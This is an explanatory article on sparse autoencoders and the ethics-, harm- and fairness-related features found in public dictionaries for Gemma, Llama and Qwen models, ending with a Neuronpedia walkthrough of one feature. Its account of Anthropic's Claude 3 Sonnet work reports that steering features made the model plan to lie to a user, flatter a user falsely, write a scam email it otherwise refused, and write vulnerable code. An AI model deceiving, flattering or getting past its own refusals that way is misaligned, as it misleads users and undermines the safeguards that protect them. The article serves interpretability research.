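# Features for ethics, harm and fairness in public sparse autoencoders for Gemma and Llama models

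## Sparse autoencoders and what Anthropic reported about Claude

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of a few components, picked from a list of many thousands. Researchers train sparse autoencoders on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. The raw activity is a long row of numbers with no obvious meaning, but many of the components, called features, correspond to something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, Korean text or a bug in a program. Some correspond to matters of right and wrong. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published the best-known examples of these in May 2024, including features for racist abuse, flattery and secrecy.

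Google DeepMind, a group at Fudan University and others have since released sparse autoencoders for models that anyone can download, and researchers have searched them for features related to ethics, harm and fairness. To judge those searches, readers need to know what a feature is and how people decide what to call it.

### The residual stream and its neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Most current models are transformers, which represent each token as a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and pass it through a stack of layers. Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open model from Google, has 42 layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. This running total is called the residual stream. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes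 it as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones, which makes it a natural place to look for what a model represents at a given depth.

Information flows only forwards through the text. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) give the example of two sentences that open with "The bar", one about closing times and the other about metal. The model's vector at "bar" cannot depend on which of these follows. Similarly, a feature for cruelty can respond to a cruel act only once the text reaches it.

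Neurons do much of the computing inside the layers, and each outputs a single number. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to understand the model by listing what each neuron responds to. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

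The standard explanation is superposition, which means that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions if few of them occur at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explored this in very small networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which a single number stores two features, +1 for the first and −1 for the second. The number shows which feature is present unless both are, in which case they cancel to zero. If each feature occurs independently in one text out of a hundred, both occur together in one out of ten thousand. Storing more features at the risk of occasional collisions suits language models, since most of what they could represent is absent from any given sentence.

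Neurons could also respond to more than one feature without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that a model could store two features in perpendicular directions that lie at 45 degrees to the neurons, and every neuron would then respond to both. In either case, the unit to look for is a direction, meaning a particular mixture of many numbers in the vector, rather than a single neuron.

### How the autoencoder rewrites a vector

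A sparse autoencoder learns such directions without anyone telling it which concepts to look for. It has two parts. The encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and computes how active each feature is:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is a row of learned weights for feature $i$, $c_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder then builds an approximation of the original vector:

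$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The vector $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, and $b$ is a bias that is the same for every token. The full set of directions is the dictionary, and the number of directions is its width. Some papers, including *Gemma Scope*, call a dictionary entry a "latent" to distinguish it from any concepts the language model itself may use.

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make a loss small. The version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used for Claude was

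$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

averaged over many tokens. The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other term is the sparsity penalty, which charges for every bit of feature activity, and $\lambda$ sets the price. Multiplying by the length of $d_i$ closes a loophole: without it the autoencoder could lower the charge by making activations tiny and directions long. Lieberum and colleagues changed two details for the Gemma dictionaries. Their encoder sets a feature to zero unless it clears a learned threshold, and their penalty counts the active features instead of adding up their strengths.

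As a made-up example of the arithmetic, suppose the residual stream has only three dimensions, and its vector at the word "mocked" in "The nurse mocked the patient" is $x = (3.6,\ 5.2,\ 2.0)$. The dictionary has four features, one more than there are dimensions, and a bias of $b = (0.5,\ 0,\ 0.5)$. For simplicity, each feature's encoder weights equal its decoder direction.

| Invented feature | Direction | Encoder offset | Result before ReLU | Activation |
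|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruelty | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | −1.32 | 5.00 | 5 |
| Hospitals | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | −2.72 | 2.00 | 2 |
| Football | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | −0.50 | −0.74 | 0 |
| French text | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | −3.50 | −0.54 | 0 |

Two features are active, and the decoder adds them up:

$$\hat{x} = (0.5, 0, 0.5) + 5\,(0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2\,(0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3.5,\ 5.2,\ 2.1)$$

The reconstruction differs from the true vector by 0.1 in two entries, giving a squared error of 0.02. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the sparsity penalty is $0.01 \times (5 + 2) = 0.07$, so the total loss is 0.09. Activating another feature at strength 3 would add 0.03 to the penalty, which is more than the error it could remove, so training would tend to leave it off. Because of this trade-off, only a few features are active on each token and the reconstruction is never quite exact.

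Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the features may not capture a sizeable part of the model's activity. The features did not simply duplicate individual neurons. In a sample from the smallest autoencoder, 82% of features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer.

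The researchers found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs in even the largest dictionary, although Sonnet could list them all. Rarer concepts needed wider dictionaries, and a model can also express a concept through several broader features at once. Failing to find a "fairness" feature in a dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

### Label, texts and steering

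After training, a feature has a number but no name. Three kinds of evidence can connect it to a moral concept: its label, the texts that activate it, and how the model's output changes when someone alters its activation.

*Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025), an illustrated introduction from Google, describes the usual way to label a feature. Researchers give a language model the passages on which the feature is most active and ask what they have in common. The model's answer, such as "expressions of moral disapproval", becomes the automatic label. This label is the weakest evidence of the three. The model usually works from a small sample of passages, and it may generalise too far or pick the wrong thing they share. Anyone who reads the same passages has all the information that went into the label.

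The texts that activate a feature are better evidence, and researchers can measure how well they fit a description. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about a thousand activations for each of four features on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations fitted the descriptions well. Weaker ones tended to occur on related things; the Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, responded faintly to other San Francisco landmarks. This could matter a good deal for moral concepts. The researchers note that features whose strongest examples are racist screeds may sometimes correspond to subtler discrimination when they activate more weakly, which a list of top-activating examples would not show. They had more trouble determining whether a feature fires on all the text that its description covers, since a feature that responds only to cruel acts,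 for example, might still miss most of them.

A feature being active also does not show that it matters to the output. Templeton and colleagues tested this by ablation, setting a feature to zero and measuring how the model's next-token prediction changed. On two prompts they examined closely, the correlation between how active a feature was and how much removing it changed the prediction was only 0.12. One prompt required the model to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The feature for California was among the five with the largest effect, although 96 other features were more strongly active across the prompt.

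Steering tests the effect directly. The experimenter fixes the feature's activation at a chosen value $\alpha$, leaves the reconstruction error as it was, and lets the model carry on from the altered vector:

$$x' = x + (\alpha - f_i(x))\, d_i$$

In the example above, setting "cruelty" to 0 changes (3.6, 5.2, 2.0) to (0.6, 1.2, 2.0), and doubling it to 10 gives (6.6, 9.2, 2.0). If the real model then wrote more kindly after the first change and more cruelly after the second, the label would have passed a causal test. Bricken and colleagues had already said in 2023 that a useful feature should fire under conditions a person can describe, and that changing it should have effects that match the description.

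A feature's label can describe when the feature fires but miss what it does when used for steering. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered small chat models with features whose top examples suggested an AI disclaiming human qualities. One model, from the Qwen family, moved into a contemplative voice, and a small Gemma model began to write as a collective "we". Jørgensen and Hansen found something similar on a larger scale in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They compared 100 random features, labeled automatically on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing dictionaries, with features they had matched to tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts. Steering with the tag-matched features brought out the named topic far more reliably. Part of the gain came from choosing better features, since the tag-matched features also steered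 better when they kept their Neuronpedia labels.

Steering also has weaknesses. Templeton and colleagues usually had to push a feature beyond any value they had observed in ordinary text to get an interesting effect, while extreme values, around 100 times the observed maximum, typically made the model produce nonsense. The effect can also vary with the prompt, and *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites cases in which steering had the opposite of its intended effect on the output. A successful experiment shows that the direction can produce the behaviour, but not whether the model relies on that direction without steering. For this reason, Shi and colleagues place steering fifth on a six-step scale of claims about features, below an account that predicts the model's behaviour in new cases.

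### The features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues found their safety-relevant features mostly by giving Sonnet a few prompts on a topic and seeing which features activated, often after removing those that also activated on contrasting prompts. Automatic labels helped them sort the results. The table lists the main groups, with strengths given as multiples of each feature's highest observed activation.

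| Group | Examples of features | Reported effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and hatred | Awareness of gender bias in professions; racist claims about crime; slurs | With the gender-bias feature on, a sentence about a nurse continued with female pronouns. A hatred feature at 20 times its maximum gave racist abuse alternating with self-condemnation. |
| Deception, power-seeking and manipulation | People deceiving others; desire to seize power; biding one's time; secrecy | With secrecy at 5 times its maximum, the model's written-out reasoning contained a plan to lie to the user. |
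| Sycophancy | Fawning praise; sarcastic praise; "me too" expressions of empathy | With fawning praise at 5 times its maximum, the model lavished compliments on a user who claimed to have invented a common saying. |
| Dangerous or criminal content | Biological weapons; making drugs; scam emails | With scam emails at 10 times its maximum, the model wrote a scam that it otherwise refused to write. |
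| Unsafe code | Security vulnerabilities; hidden backdoors | With the vulnerability feature at 5 times its maximum, the model wrote code with a memory bug that it normally avoided. |

These groups are kinds of harm. The paper has no heading for fairness, duty or moral judgement, although a few of its features are related to these topics. One represented openness and honesty. In a small experiment on lying, the researchers asked Sonnet to forget a word, which it cannot do, and by default it claimed to have complied. When they turned up the honesty feature, Sonnet answered accurately. When they instead set a feature for inner conflict to twice its maximum, Sonnet gave the word and explained that it could not really forget it. Another feature, active on passages about drugs, fraud, slurs and abuse, contributed more than any other to the word "cannot" when a user asked how to make methamphetamine.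 This is weak evidence of a link between recognising harm and refusing a request, because it is an estimate from a single prompt.

Anthropic's researchers warned against reading much into the existence of these features, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. They also thought the features unsurprising, since the model was trained on a vast range of human writing that includes many stories of betrayal and flattery. In a summary for general readers, Anthropic likewise wrote that the sycophancy feature meant Claude could be sycophantic, not that it would be. The researchers also stated in the paper that they had not shown any of the features to be useful for safety.

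The steering results also need some caution, because they are striking individual outputs without success rates over many prompts. In the one comparison with another method, the researchers compared features with simple steering vectors, which they made by subtracting the model's average activity on one or two contrasting texts from its activity on texts about the concept. The vectors did about as well in two of seven cases and failed in the other five. But feature steering had already worked in all seven, which biases the comparison in its favor. Templeton and colleagues say one of the work's main limitations is that it lacks a rigorous test of whether features reflect the model's real computations.

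### Base models, chat models and access

Developers make a chatbot in two stages. They first train a base model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. They then train it further to follow instructions, answer users and decline some requests, which produces a chat model, also called an instruction-tuned model.

Claude 3 Sonnet was a chat model, but Anthropic trained its dictionaries on text that resembled pretraining data and contained none of the human-and-assistant conversations used in fine-tuning. The steering experiments show that the features still worked on conversations, which suggests that features learned from one kind of text can be used on another. The experiments did not test whether features learned from a base model would fit the chat model made from it, because Anthropic used the same chat model to train the dictionaries and run the experiments.

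Outsiders could not check any of this on Sonnet itself. Anthropic put example texts for many features online, so readers could compare labels with passages, but it kept the model's weights and size private. Nobody else could run new text through the dictionary, look for a fairness feature that the paper had not mentioned, or repeat the steering. The same obstacle applies to OpenAI's later findings about cruel and villainous "persona" features in its own models. Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope partly because dictionaries for proprietary models are hard for others to build on, and the Fudan group's Llama Scope made the same kind of search possible on Meta's Llama 3.1. An independent researcher who has the weights of both the model and the dictionary can gather all three kinds of evidence. However, most of the Gemma Scope dictionaries were trained on base models, so researchers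 who want to study the chat model often have to use features from the base model.

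## The public dictionaries for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models

Researchers looking for features about cruelty or fairness can choose from six main collections of dictionaries. Google DeepMind released the earliest, Gemma Scope, in 2024 for its Gemma 2 models. In October of that year, *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) covered Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The interpretability company Goodfire followed in January 2025 with dictionaries for two Llama chat models, announced in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. Later in 2025, Arditi and Chen released dictionaries for one Llama and one Qwen chat model. The two most recent collections are *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), for Gemma 3, and *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), for Alibaba's Qwen models.

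A sparse autoencoder can only learn features for things that occur in its training text. If that text contains few insults or requests for help with a crime, the autoencoder will probably have few features for them, even if the model represents them well.

| Suite | Models | Base or chat | Layers | Width | Training text | Published | Licence or access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B, 9B, 27B | Base | All in 2B and 9B; three in 27B | 16K to 1M | Same kind of text as Gemma 1's pretraining | August 2024 | CC-BY-4.0 |
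| Gemma Scope, chat part | Gemma 2 9B | Chat | 9, 20 and 31 | 16K, 128K | The same documents inside chat markers | August 2024 | CC-BY-4.0 |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Base | All 32 | 32K, 128K | SlimPajama (web pages, books, code, papers) | October 2024 | Open download |
| Goodfire | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | Chat | 19 in 8B; 50 in 70B | About 64K in 70B | Real chats (LMSYS-Chat-1M) | January 2025 | Llama 3.1 and 3.3 licences |
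| Arditi and Chen | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | Chat | Every fourth | 128K | About 70% general text, 30% chats, 0.5% harmful training examples | 2025 | Open download |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | Both | All | 16K to 1M | Base: pretraining text. Chat: Gemma's replies to users' prompts | December 2025 | CC-BY-4.0 |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Base, except Qwen3.5 27B | All | 32K to 128K | The company's own pretraining text | May 2026 | Open download |

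In model names, M and B stand for millions and billions of parameters. In dictionary widths, K stands for 1,024, so a 128K dictionary has 131,072 features.

### How TopK and JumpReLU choose the active features

All of these autoencoders compute a raw score for every feature, $z_i = w_i \cdot x + c_i$, and then apply a rule that sets most scores to zero. The simplest rule, plain ReLU, keeps every positive score. In *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, Goodfire explained that it chose ReLU for an earlier Llama 3 8B dictionary because the newer rules seemed to produce some features that are active very often. The company kept broadly the same method for its later dictionaries. The other suites use TopK, JumpReLU or a variant of either.

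TopK ranks the positive scores on each token and keeps the K highest. JumpReLU has no ranking. Each feature has its own threshold $\theta_i$, which the autoencoder learns during training:

$$f_i(x) = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The table below applies the three rules to made-up scores at the word "mocked" in "The nurse mocked the patient".

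| Invented feature | Score | Plain ReLU | TopK with K = 2 | Threshold | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruelty | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Past-tense verbs | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Hospitals | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Abuse of authority | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Football | −0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

TopK drops "abuse of authority" because other features scored higher. On a token where fewer features scored higher, the same score of 0.8 could have been kept. Under JumpReLU, the other features' scores don't affect whether a feature is kept, so the number of active features can vary from token to token. A practical advantage of TopK is that researchers set the number of active features in advance, so the autoencoder can train on reconstruction error alone, without a sparsity penalty.

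He and colleagues used both rules. They trained with TopK and K set to 50, ranking each feature by its score multiplied by the length of its decoder direction, which measures how much it would add to the reconstruction. After training, they replaced the ranking with a single threshold, chosen so that 50 features would be active on average. They did this partly so that a feature wouldn't stay inactive just because others were stronger. Arditi and Chen used a variant called BatchTopK, which pools the scores from many tokens and keeps an average of 64 per token. *Qwen-Scope* uses ordinary TopK, with K set to 50 or 100.

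Both rules discard weak activations by design. This could hide morally relevant ones, such as the weak responses to subtler discrimination that Templeton and colleagues suspected in Claude.

A less sparse dictionary should lose fewer of these cases. Lieberum and colleagues released each Gemma Scope dictionary at several levels of sparsity, more than 2,000 dictionaries in total. They trained each one separately, so feature 500 in one has no particular connection to feature 500 in another. A study that reports a "cruelty" feature by number must therefore give the model, layer, width and sparsity for others to find it.

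### Dictionaries for base models

Gemma Scope's main release has over 400 sparse autoencoders and more than 30 million features, counting each combination of model, layer, position and width once. The features represent far fewer than 30 million different concepts. Lieberum and colleagues expect many to overlap, partly because they trained dictionaries at three places in every layer of the two smaller models. The work took more than a fifth of the computing that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and each dictionary learned from 4 to 16 billion tokens. Few academic groups could train dictionaries on this scale, so most search ones that someone else has trained.

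Coverage is uneven across the models. Gemma 2 2B has 16K and 64K dictionaries at every layer, and Gemma 2 9B has 16K and 128K ones, so researchers can follow a moral concept through every layer of either model. The 27B model has dictionaries at only three of its 46 layers. Each of the smaller models also has dictionaries with a million features at three layers. Reconstructions were poor on European Parliament proceedings in many languages, which the dictionaries' developers attribute to training text that was probably mostly English. The dictionaries may also capture moral vocabulary in other languages less well.

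It is unclear which dictionary width suits moral features best. Features in a narrow dictionary often seem to split into more specialised ones in a wider dictionary, so a single "cruelty" feature could become separate features for bullying, torture and cruelty to animals. Lieberum et al. say it is unclear whether this helps or hurts, and they trained dictionaries at six widths on one middle layer of each smaller model so that others could study it. Wider dictionaries can also add new features. He et al. found a feature for Brexit in their 128K dictionary, while the closest match in the 32K one was a general feature for historical movements.

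Llama Scope has 256 sparse autoencoders, covering 32 layers with four positions per layer and two widths per position. Sixty-four cover the residual stream. Another 64 are transcoders, which predict the output of part of a layer from its input and are mainly useful for tracing how one feature leads to another. Llama Scope was trained on SlimPajama, which is public, so outsiders could count how often insults or moral arguments occur in the training text. They can't do this for Gemma Scope because Google's pretraining text is private.

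He and colleagues also studied a group of features connected to harm. They started from a feature in the middle of Llama 3.1 8B that was active on historical events that hurt many people, and collected 35 others with similar decoder directions from three dictionaries. They measured similarity by cosine, which is 1 for matching directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The least similar pair in the group scored 0.28, compared with about 0.1 for the most similar pair of random directions. GPT-4o labelled the features from their top-activating examples, and its labels included the Holocaust, the September 11 attacks, pandemics, hurricanes and climate change.

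The researchers called this group "threats to humanity", but the labels describe topics and provide no evidence that the features distinguish wrongs such as massacres from misfortunes such as natural disasters. The group also includes Brexit and a feature for historical periods. Without steering or tests on contrasting texts, the group is evidence that Llama represents catastrophes in related directions, but much weaker evidence that it represents them as morally bad.

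Not every feature has a clear meaning. He and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 768 features for consistency, checked some by hand, and found no discernible pattern in about 10%. The ratings used only the 20 passages on which each feature was most active.

*Qwen-Scope* covers seven models, including two with 30 and 35 billion parameters that use only a fraction of them on each token. It covers the residual stream at every layer, and its makers report hardly any dead features, meaning features that never become active. Their steering examples concern language and literary style. In one, they stopped a model from slipping into Chinese by suppressing a Chinese-language feature. They also built a toxicity classifier, but anyone studying fairness or moral judgement has to find the relevant features themselves.

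### What the chat dictionaries learned from

Dictionaries called "chat dictionaries" are trained in several different ways. Lieberum and colleagues trained the ones in Gemma Scope on the same documents they had used for the base models, rather than on conversations. They put the marker that opens a user's turn before each document and the marker that opens the model's reply after it. Then they recorded the Gemma 2 9B chat model's activations on everything except the first marker.

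The training text is roughly like a chat in which a user pasted in a web page and the recording stopped before the model could answer. The documents may contain people refusing requests or warning one another, but they contain no replies from Gemma. The model could be getting ready to refuse only at the closing marker, where it prepares its answer. Failing to find a refusal feature in these dictionaries is therefore weak evidence that the chat model lacks one. Lieberum and colleagues released these dictionaries mainly for comparison with the base-trained ones, which already worked fairly well on the chat model.

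McDougall and colleagues changed this for Gemma 3. They took user prompts from two public collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and had each chat model write its own replies. They also started each chat-trained dictionary from the finished base-trained one and trained it further on these exchanges. A feature therefore usually has a counterpart under the same number in the other dictionary, which makes the two much easier to compare. For instance, a researcher could check whether a feature for insults fires on different text after the extra training.

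Gemma Scope 2 covers the base and chat versions of all five sizes of Gemma 3, with dictionaries of 16K and 256K features at every layer. Four layers in each model have more sizes to choose from, up to a million features on the residual stream. Google's download page for one of the chat versions, *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, recommends widths of 64K or 256K from those four layers for most purposes, with 30 to 60 features active per token. The suite also uses Matryoshka training, in which a small first part of the dictionary must reconstruct the activations by itself before the rest adds detail. According to Google DeepMind's announcement of *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), this helps the dictionaries pick up more useful concepts and fixes some flaws in the original suite. Matryoshka training could help keep a general feature for cruelty from splitting into narrow ones.

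The announcement illustrates the suite with a feature for online scams and fraudulent emails. Anthropic also reported a feature for this topic in Claude. The highlighted phrases include "Nigerian Prince", "defrauding" and "spot a scam", the last of which would fit a warning to potential victims. The feature seems to respond to the subject of fraud, whether the text is fraudulent or helps people avoid fraud.

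Arditi and Chen added real conversations to general training text because they wanted to study emergent misalignment and thought the relevant features would be most common in chats. About 0.5% of their text came from the insecure code and bad medical advice that researchers use to produce emergent misalignment. Even this small share may have made it easier for the dictionaries to learn features for this material. The full mix had 500 million tokens, an eighth of the smallest amount in Gemma Scope, so rare concepts had fewer chances to occur.

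Goodfire trained its dictionaries only on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations between people and chatbots, after finding that features from web text were less useful for chat. The dictionaries cover one layer in each of two models and average 91 active features per token in the 8B model and 121 in the 70B model. Qwen-Scope's dictionaries for the Qwen3.5 27B chat model were trained on pretraining text, which is closer to Anthropic's approach with Claude 3 Sonnet.

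### The features that Goodfire removed

Goodfire removed harmful and dead features from its dictionaries before releasing them. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* reports that this filtering removed about 30% of the features from the Llama 3.1 8B dictionary and about 3.5% from the Llama 3.3 70B dictionary. Goodfire did not report how many of the removed features were harmful and how many were dead, so readers cannot tell whether the 8B dictionary had many more harmful features or just many more dead ones.

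Goodfire wrote that most of the harmful features related to graphic descriptions of criminal content, which reflected parts of the LMSYS conversations. The download pages for the 8B and 70B dictionaries also state that the company removed "toxic features" before release. Safety researchers could ask for them by email.

This makes the Goodfire dictionaries a poor place to look for harm features. If a search for torture or sexual violence finds nothing, the filter may be the reason, so little can be concluded about Llama. Any count of harm features would also be too low to compare fairly with a count from Llama Scope or from Arditi and Chen's dictionaries. The filter also limits steering. The model's activity along a direction that Goodfire removed ends up in the reconstruction error, which steering leaves unchanged. An experimenter could therefore turn off every remaining violence feature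 and still leave much of the model's representation of violence in place.

Features for honesty, praise or equal treatment are probably still included, since the filter targeted a different kind of content, but outsiders would need a list of the removed features to be sure. Counting the entries in the file is unlikely to help, because the 70B download is 4.3 gigabytes, about the right size for all 65,536 features. Goodfire may have blanked the removed entries without renumbering the rest. In that case, a feature that never activates could be either dead or deleted.

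By February 2026 Goodfire had also withdrawn its demo and its API, which let other people's programs use the dictionaries. Its download pages had directed users to the API for the features' labels. The weights are still available, and Neuronpedia hosts the 70B dictionary with its own automatic labels, so people can still search it by keyword. These labels may differ from Goodfire's because Goodfire's labelling method relied on Claude, while Neuronpedia's page for one of the features shows a label by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. To check an older study that relied on a Goodfire label, researchers can run the study's texts through the weights and see whether the feature responds as reported.

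### Newer dictionaries

Researchers continue to release dictionaries for newer models. Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs* include a Matryoshka dictionary with about 131,000 features for layer 30 of Gemma 4 31B. People can browse it on Neuronpedia. Researchers can look for a moral feature in a single layer, but they need dictionaries for other layers to find where the feature first appears and how many layers it persists through.

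Unlike Goodfire, *Safety Dictionary Top-K* deliberately adds harmful material to its training text. Half of the text is from SlimPajama, and the other half pairs prompts from BeaverTails, a collection of questions about harmful subjects, with the model's own replies. Each dictionary has 65,536 features and is trained on equal amounts of base-model and chat-model activations, so researchers can use the same features to study both models. The dictionaries should be a good source of features for different kinds of harm. But because half of the training text is about harm, the number of these features would be a poor measure of how much of the model's own representation concerns harm.

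## Searching for moral features on Neuronpedia

Readers can look for moral features on the website Neuronpedia without downloading a dictionary. It hosts at least part of each of the six collections, including the dictionaries that Arditi and Chen made to study misaligned personas. Each feature has its own page. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created the site and leads it at Decode Research, an interpretability group. Its listed backers include Anthropic, Open Philanthropy and the Long Term Future Fund.

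Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, dates Neuronpedia's start to the summer of 2023, when it was a reference work for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Visitors could play a game in which they explained what neurons respond to. They wrote more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. In early 2024 Lin closed the game and turned the site into a service for researchers who work with sparse autoencoders, a change described in *Announcing Neuronpedia*. By March 2025, when he published its code, the site held more than 50 million explanations.

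### Finding a feature

Visitors to Neuronpedia can search for a concept such as "cruelty" and get the features whose labels are closest in meaning. The search can cover the whole site or a single model or dictionary. It is quick but uses only the labels, so it returns mislabeled features and misses a cruelty feature labeled "violent scenes". The research group Google PAIR offers a smaller alternative, a map of 16,384 Gemma Scope features grouped by topic, which visitors can also search by label. Many of these features concern programming.

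Searching with a text avoids the dependence on labels. The visitor pastes in a passage, and the site runs the model on it and lists the features with the highest activations. Neuronpedia demonstrates this with a sentence about Dickens's *Great Expectations*. When the search counts only the tokens of the title, the top result is a feature active on the word "Great". Similarly, the strongest features on "The nurse mocked the patient" may concern hospitals or the past tense, so the visitor has to look at the features active on "mocked" and compare the results with those for a harmless sentence such as "The nurse helped the patient".

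Lin (2025), in *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast*, introduced a search that lists the top features for each token, in one dictionary at a time. It can hide features that fire on more than a chosen share of tokens, because very common features would otherwise crowd out the rest. On Neuronpedia's page for one of Arditi and Chen's dictionaries, the limit is 0.75%, and a broad moral feature could exceed it and be hidden. Lin raised the limit to avoid this problem when he looked for a feature that fires on all words beginning with "z". He then used the site's API to test the feature on 427 such words from a Scrabble list, and it fired on every one. Researchers could similarly test a cruelty feature on a few hundred short accounts of cruel acts that never use the word "cruel", and count how many it misses.

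According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, visitors to the feature's own page can type in a text to see where the feature fires, vote on its label, write their own label, leave a comment or add the feature to a list. A language model scores some of the labels out of 100. To get a new automatic label, the visitor picks a model to write it and supplies an access key from that model's provider. The site also has a steering page, where visitors turn a feature up or down and chat with the altered model in the browser.

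### Feature 3614

A label search for ethics can lead to feature 3614 in layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. Neuronpedia's page for it has these entries:

| Entry | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "concepts related to ethics and moral values" | GPT-4o mini wrote it at the request of an automated account |
| Dictionary | Gemma Scope, residual stream, 16,384 features | Trained on the base model; 84 features are active on an average token |
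| Sample | 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens each | Passages from the Pile, a public text collection |
| Positive logits | moral 1.14, ethics 0.98, morality 0.94, ethical 0.93 | Next tokens that the feature's direction favours most |
| Negative logits | excitedly −0.54, adieu −0.52, stroke −0.51 | Next tokens that it disfavours most |
| Density | 0.281% | How often the feature is active |
| Lists and comments | None | No visitor had left a public note |

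A logit is the score that a model gives to a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. To compute it, the model multiplies the final residual-stream vector by a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. The logits on a feature page come from the same multiplication, with the feature's decoder direction $d_i$ in place of the residual stream:

$$\ell_{i,t} = u_t \cdot d_i$$

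Here $u_t$ is the stored vector for token $t$. The invented cruelty feature from earlier has direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). If the stored vector for "cruel" were (1.0, 0.5, 0.2), the feature's logit for that word would be 0.6 + 0.4 + 0 = 1.0. A stored vector of (0.5, −0.5, 0.3) for "goal" would give 0.3 − 0.4 + 0 = −0.1. This calculation doesn't run any text through the model, so the logits don't depend on the passages used to write the label.

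Read literally, 1.14 means that one unit of activation raises the score of "moral" by 1.14, which roughly triples its odds against a token with a logit of zero. This ignores the twelve layers that process the vector after layer 13 and the rescaling Gemma applies before its last step. *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* warns that a feature's direct effect on the next token is only part of what it does. The order of the tokens is therefore more informative than the numbers.

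The page for feature 3614 lists ten positive logits, all spellings of five words: "moral", "morals", "morality", "ethics" and "ethical". "Wrong", "cruel" and "fair" are absent. This fits a feature for talk about morality better than one for moral judgement, which people mostly express without those five words. The negative logits have no visible theme, which is common according to the same post.

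Logits can also give a poor idea of when a feature fires. The post examines a feature in GPT-2 Small, nicknamed the "patriarchy" feature, whose direction raises the logits for "Mr" and some boys' names and lowers them for words related to women. But on prompts, the feature often fired on punctuation after "he" or "his".

The page gives no unit for the density percentage. Researchers normally measure density as a share of tokens, as in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), which concerns features active on 10% to 50% of tokens. The dictionary's numbers are consistent with this reading. If 84 of 16,384 features are active on an average token, the average feature is active on 84 / 16,384 = 0.51% of tokens, and 0.281% is a little over half of that. If 0.281% were instead a share of prompts, the feature would be active in only about 104 passages, which would make it extremely rare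 by the dictionary's standards.

The sample contains 36,864 × 128 = 4,718,592 tokens, so feature 3614 fires on roughly 13,000 of them, or one in 356. That seems too many for just the word "moral" and its variations. A GPT-2 feature on Neuronpedia labelled "instances of the word 'moral' and its variations" has a density of 0.023%, a twelfth of feature 3614's. The comparison is rough because the models and dictionaries differ, but it suggests that feature 3614 also fires on other words in moral discussions, or in other kinds of text.

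The GPT-2 feature also has a longer label, which lists moral courage, moral authority, moral duty and several other items, almost all containing the word "moral". The short label probably explains the same passages, although the long one sounds like it describes a feature for ethical theory.

### A safety feature in Llama and an ethics feature in an early Gemma

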